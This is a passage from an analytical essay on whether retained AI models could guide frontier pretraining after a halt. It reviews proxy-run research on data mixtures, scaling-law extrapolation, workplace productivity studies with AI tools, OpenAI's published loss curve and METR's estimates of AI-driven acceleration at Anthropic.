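RegMix used 112 of the short proxies and produced a mixture that ranked slightly worse than giving every source an equal share. Each proxy took 46 chip-hours, more than TasteVal allows for a whole project. Li and colleagues instead trained one model for each source and averaged the models' parameters in different proportions to imitate different mixtures. This matched the overall accuracy of the 12-billion-token proxies with about a sixth of the training.

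Much smaller models can rank mixtures well if researchers measure how much probability the models give to the correct answer, rather than whether they solve the task. A model too weak to solve a problem can still show progress on this measure. In *Olmix*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) measured small models this way and compared them with a one-billion-parameter model trained on the same mixtures, using 52 tasks that included mathematics and code. The rank correlation was 0.73 for models with one million parameters, the size that RegMix originally used, and above 0.89 for models with 15 million or more. The choice of measure may explain most of the difference from Li and colleagues' results, which relied on ordinary test scores.

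The training settings matter as well. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, found that a slight increase in the learning rate could reverse which of two datasets looked better in the same small model. For a single training step with learning rate η, the change in loss is roughly

change in loss ≈ −η · G + (η² / 2) · H

G measures how well the data pushes the model in a useful direction, and H measures the harm from overshooting. Suppose one dataset has G = 1.0 and H = 4, and another has G = 0.9 and H = 1. At a learning rate of η = 0.01, the first dataset lowers the loss more, by 0.0098 against about 0.0090. At η = 0.1, the second lowers it more, by 0.085 against 0.080. A large team tunes the learning rate to its data, so comparing datasets at one arbitrary rate can mislead the team.

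To fix this, Wang and colleagues train the small models at a learning rate at least 30 times lower than usual, so that the first term dominates. The models learn little, but their ranking of 23 datasets had a correlation above 0.95 with the ranking from tuned one-billion-parameter models. This know-how about running trials is now in print, so a retained model that has read it could avoid a mistake that Wang and colleagues say is standard practice.

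### A gap of 17,000 times

None of these controlled comparisons comes near the size of a frontier run. An H100 chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so TasteVal's budget of 40 hours comes to

40 × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 5.8 × 10¹⁹ operations

A run of 10²⁴ operations, the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty, is about 17,000 times larger. By the common rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, the smaller budget would train a model with 700 million parameters and the larger one a model with about 90 billion. The gap is even larger for each experiment, because an agent divides its budget among many. If it runs 24 of equal size, as Claude Opus 5.5 roughly did, each is about 400,000 times smaller than the large run. In AutoData, the benefit had vanished by the largest models, which took only about 150 times as much computation as the smallest.

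The ratio does not mean that a small trial captures only a 17,000th of what matters. Loss usually falls along a predictable curve as computation C grows:

loss = E + A · C^(−α)

E is the loss that no amount of computation removes, and α sets how fast the rest shrinks. Engineers fit this curve to several small runs and extend it to larger ones. Wadell and colleagues added terms for badly chosen settings, such as a poor learning rate. They estimate that these terms, together with a more efficient choice of runs, cut the computation needed to fit their curves tenfold.

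Curves can also show that the best choice changes with size. Suppose mixture B has 3 percent more removable loss than mixture A in a small run, but α is 0.06 for B and 0.05 for A. After a 17,000-fold increase in computation, B has about 7 percent less than A. Runs at several sizes could show this change, but a single small run of each mixture would favor A. The K2 team used this reasoning when it chose the web-heavy mixture that had done worse in its largest trials.

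Such changes of slope do occur. *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (2026) reports that removing code from the training data cut the exponent for one programming test from 0.45 to 0.18. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) reports that as models grow, the best share of knowledge-rich text rises while the best shares of mathematics and code fall. An engineer who copied a small model's best mixture for a larger one would therefore include too much code, though she could estimate from the curves how much to cut.

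Extending a curve so far magnifies small errors. If the estimate of α is off by 0.005, the predicted removable loss after a 17,000-fold increase is off by about 5 percent, many times the margins in AutoData. Scaling curves are therefore useful for finding large mistakes in a mixture but unreliable for small ones. They also describe runs that remain stable, so a smooth curve can't be used to predict a loss spike.

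The figure of 17,000 also reflects one benchmark's budget, not what a halt would allow. The draft treaty's ceiling is only 100 times its reporting threshold, so a retained model could test its extrapolations at sizes much closer to the target if the limits on research allowed it.

### What large runs still have to teach, and to whom

Small-scale research on instabilities has mostly followed failures in large runs, explaining them and testing remedies. Wortsman and colleagues, for example, knew which two failures to look for because both had already occurred in large runs. But small runs can sometimes give advance warning, as they did of the problem with AdamW's constant.

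Judgment about a particular large run, such as how far to roll it back, is the hardest kind to get without the run itself. Finding the cause of a failure may also require records that only the run can produce. According to *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026), the usual loss and gradient measurements do not record which training examples were involved, so its developers built a separate system to reconstruct those examples after something goes wrong.

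People face a similar limit. Wang and colleagues write that there is "little theoretical guidance or human intuition" to direct choices about data. After their tests, the MIST team still could not trace the spikes to any particular data. The K2 team advised expecting spikes early, but this advice failed on its own next models. Hand-tuned mixtures can also be improved on. In *MergeMix* (2026), researchers used an eight-billion-parameter model to choose a mixture automatically, and it beat a hand-tuned one when used for a later stage of training a model twice that size.

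Engineers at frontier companies have an advantage because they have watched large runs that nobody outside has seen. But each has watched only a few, with different data and designs, which makes it hard to learn general rules. Neither they nor a retained model would have any experience with faults that appear only at a size nobody has yet reached.

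## Evidence from AI in use at workplaces and AI companies

To hold most things fixed, experimenters have to replace a working team with a simplified task, which leaves out colleagues, deadlines and years of unwritten habits. Researchers have also measured what happens when real teams use language models in customer support, in software development and at AI companies.

### A support assistant trained on good workers' chats

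*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support workers at a large software company. The company gave some of them an AI assistant that read each chat and suggested replies, which the worker could use, edit or ignore. Workers got the assistant at different times, so the study could compare those who had it with those still waiting for it.

The assistant was a version of GPT-3 that its developer had trained further on the company's past chats. Each chat was labeled with its outcome and whether the worker was a top performer. The model could therefore learn which questions and phrases were associated with quick solutions, without anyone having to ask the top performers to explain what they did.

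Workers with the assistant resolved 15 percent more problems an hour on average. The gain was about 30 percent for less experienced and less skilled workers, while the most experienced became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little. Workers with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as workers without it who had more than six months' experience. When the assistant temporarily stopped working, people who had been using it were still more productive than before they got it, which suggests they had learned from it.

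This is good evidence that a model can learn know-how from what skilled people do and pass it on, and it agrees with the experiment on math tutors. But the record was very large, with about three million chats in the economists' data compared with 105 rollbacks in the K2 team's newer runs. The study also gives no reason to expect the same from a model that had seen only what the company published.

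### Programmers on familiar code

Software development comes closer to model training. Earlier studies had broadly found that AI made programmers more productive, but one test on familiar projects found the opposite. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, report a randomized trial that METR ran with tools from February to June 2025. Sixteen programmers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, in open-source projects that they had worked on for five years on average. The equivalent of a coin flip decided whether the programmer could use AI on a task. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The result is a percentage change in time:

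S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

The programmers predicted that AI would cut the time they spent on tasks by 24 percent. Measured times were instead 19 percent longer with AI, which adds about 23 minutes to a two-hour task. Afterwards, the programmers still believed that AI had saved them 20 percent of their time.

Becker and colleagues looked into 20 possible causes and found evidence for five. One was that the AI did not use important tacit knowledge about the project. DX, a company that sells tools for measuring programmers' productivity, reports that one participant compared the AI to "a new contributor who doesn't yet understand the codebase".

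The evidence for this cause is thin because it comes from the programmers' own reports, and they were wrong about whether AI had slowed them down. They lost more time on the tasks they knew best, as expected if the AI lacked their unwritten knowledge, but programmers who know a task well are already fast and have less to gain from any help. A better test would have been to write down the missing context for the AI on some tasks. Some of the AI's mistakes were also lapses in ordinary good practice. In preliminary tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet working alone often got the core of a task right but left out documentation and tests or broke style rules.

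The trial is now mainly of historical interest. METR began a second one in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code, and reported the results the following February (METR, 2026).

| Programmers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 people | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 people from the first | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new people | −4% | −15% to +9% |

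Both of the newer results are consistent with no effect, but METR believes they probably understate the benefit. Some programmers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and between 30 and 50 percent of those who took part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier. METR concludes that AI was likely speeding programmers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but that its data are very weak evidence about how much.

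The ten returning programmers still knew their own projects well, and they had presumably not written down everything that the AI lacked. If AI went from slowing them down to speeding them up, either the newer agents inferred more of the missing context from the code, or the context had never mattered as much as the programmers thought. The group is too small and self-selected to show which explanation is right. The result also may not apply to frontier training, because an agent on an open-source project can read and run all the code, while an outsider who wants to know why a company rolled back a training run has neither the logs nor the model.

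### OpenAI's loss record

AI companies are the only places where models work on frontier training, and they publish little about it. In November 2026 OpenAI made an exception and released the loss of its base models, which are models as they stand after pretraining. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same code, which OpenAI took from its codebase and had kept out of the training data. In an analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. METR has since put the ratio at between four and ten, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

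A fall of 0.156 in the loss multiplies the typical probability the models assign to the correct token by e^0.156, or about 1.17. That probability was therefore rising by about 17 percent a year on OpenAI's code, compared with about 2 percent before.

The test text here is code written by frontier engineers. A model that predicts it better has learned more about how such people write programs, including habits they never explain. However, most tokens in any program are routine, such as brackets and repeated variable names, and the code records what the engineers decided but not why, so a lower loss on it does not show that a model could make those decisions.

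Loss also misses a large part of what makes models capable. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. This is a drawback for regulating AI by its loss but an advantage for judging progress in pretraining, because nobody can mistake a gain from reinforcement learning for a better pretraining run.

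But the record does not separate the effects of better choices from those of bigger runs. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same chart with training computation on the horizontal axis, to help tell them apart. He also expects some future gains to come from dull work such as deciding how much code to put in the training data. Hugging Face's team faced that decision with SmolLM3. It also affects how to read OpenAI's chart, because a company that raised the share of code would see its loss on code fall even if its models had become no better at anything else.

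Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits to using a small amount of test data. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov checked whether testing on code is misleading. He measured the losses of the base models behind 19 downloadable reasoning models on code, web text and miscellaneous text. The three measures were strongly correlated, and the choice between them made little difference to his estimates of how capabilities grow. Testing on code is therefore probably not a serious problem for those models, though OpenAI may have changed its data more than their developers did.

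### AI assistance or a backlog of human work

If the acceleration is real, one possible cause is that AI began contributing to OpenAI's research. Models would then be supplying some of pretraining engineers' know-how, or at least letting the engineers work through their ideas much faster.

gw (2026), a pseudonymous critic on the forum LessWrong, offers a less dramatic explanation in *gw's Shortform*, arguing that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then fixed the problem and released the benefit of all that research at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. With the problem fixed, OpenAI could also put more computing power into pretraining. Five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, enough time for a larger run, since outsiders estimate that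 the biggest runs take three or four months. gw does not claim to be certain of this account, but regards it as the one that other explanations must improve on.

For the two bad years, gw cites SemiAnalysis, a newsletter about chips and AI. The report comes from outside OpenAI, but the company's own figures fit it fairly well. Mowshowitz points out that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and that improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. The exception is GPT-4.5, a larger model, so OpenAI had some success with increasing model size.

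The size of the acceleration is no obstacle to gw's account either. Following the two fitted lines, the loss fell by about 0.044 in the two years before February 2026 and by about 0.117 in the nine months after:

(2 × 0.022 + 0.75 × 0.156) / 2.75 ≈ 0.06 a year

A steady fall of 0.06 a year from February 2024 would have led to the same loss in November 2026. If human researchers with growing amounts of computing would have achieved roughly this rate without the delay, the later models have only caught up, and no contribution from AI is needed to explain their progress. It is unknown whether a healthy program would improve at this rate. Nine months of data are too few to tell, but a longer record will provide a better test, because gains from a backlog run out, while gains from AI should keep growing as the models improve.

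OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, seems to expect AI's main contribution to come in the future. According to Lorica, Pachocki thinks AI could contribute to a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027. This is weak evidence that such breakthroughs did not cause most of the fall in 2026.

If gw is right, OpenAI needed about two years to get large pretraining runs working as it wanted, even though it had experts, chips and its own archives throughout. A government restarting after a long halt, with retained models but few engineers, might have similar trouble. The models of late 2026 might solve it faster than people did in 2024, but the record gives no way to estimate how much faster.

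Anthropic published its own loss curve on December 4, 2026. Techkoll reports that, in METR's view, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than at OpenAI, partly because OpenAI's loss had been relatively flat beforehand while Anthropic's kept falling. The companies used different test data, so the levels are not comparable. If repairs at OpenAI caused much of the sharp bend in its curve, one would expect the two curves to differ in shape this way. Those repairs cannot explain any faster fall at Anthropic, which probably had another cause, such as AI assistance, larger models or more staff.

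### What sped up Anthropic's research

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that, for its assessment of Anthropic, METR's team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed roughly 15 employees. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration in progress. On the simplest reading, if progress has doubled in speed, it would be about 1.2 times its earlier speed without AI.

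Both numbers are uncertain. The acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration, but thinks factors other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025.

Outsiders have suggested what those factors might be. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous author's page of short posts going back to 2024, points out that OpenAI's rate of progress doubled in 2024, around the time it introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. Nobody credited that speedup to AI assistance. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar amount about a year later, so it may have made the same change in method later.

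dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that it also fits a one-time jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a more moderate acceleration to about 1.6 times the earlier pace. Of the 11 researchers whom METR quotes, two mentioned hiring, and one of them considered it the biggest factor. A third favored an explanation that Anthropic redacted, leaving only the information that it was not AI.

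Even if AI caused most of the acceleration, it may not have supplied the judgment. Suppose a researcher spends half her time writing and debugging code, and a model reduces that half to almost nothing. She can then do twice as much research while still making every decision herself. Davidson says the cause could be more help with coding than expected, better performance at research, or something else. METR's finding that progress roughly doubled therefore doesn't show how much research taste the models have.

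No one has directly measured how much judgment the staff still supply, but the evidence suggests that they supplied a good deal in late 2026. Hiring would not have been anyone's main explanation if experienced people had stopped mattering. Mowshowitz also quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and automation is plausibly near complete by the end of that year. That timeline implies that people were still leading the research in November 2026.

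METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic's models of July 2026 had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research. METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

### Why company results cannot isolate public text

A model working at an AI company has at least three sources of know-how. It has learned from public papers and code. It may be able to read internal records, such as logs of earlier runs and unpublished experimental results. It also works with experts who choose the question, notice when an answer is wrong and try again. When a training run goes well, the company sees only the combined result of these sources.

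The internal records clearly have value. Anthropic told METR that it had redacted "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If a few passages in a report could speed up a competitor, the competitor's engineers and models had not worked out everything in them from public sources. An archive could preserve those passages through a halt, as it could the few valuable lines of code that Anthropic's CEO described.

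Experts' contributions are harder to see because good supervision hides a model's mistakes. If an engineer rejects nine bad suggestions and accepts the tenth, the record shows a successful change, and the model may get the credit. The support study at least compared workers who had the assistant with workers who did not. To find out what a model can do alone, a company would need to compare the model's work with and without the experts.

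A fuller experiment would give the same model the same chips under four conditions:

| | With experienced staff | Without experienced staff |
|---|---|---|
| **With internal records** | How AI companies work now | A halt after which the archives survive |
| **Public text only** | New experts hired from elsewhere | A halt after which the archives are lost |

The published results from OpenAI and Anthropic all come from the upper left cell, while the argument about a halt concerns the two cells on the right. Results for the other cells probably can't be estimated by simply subtracting the contribution of staff or records from the upper left result. Records may be of little use without someone who knows which ones matter, as PaperRepro's trouble with unfiltered papers suggests, or a model may be able to find the relevant ones itself. TasteVal comes closest to the lower right cell, since its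 models choose experiments without a company's staff or files, but at a tiny fraction of frontier scale. To run the full experiment, a company would have to hand a very expensive training run to a model and tell its best engineers not to intervene.
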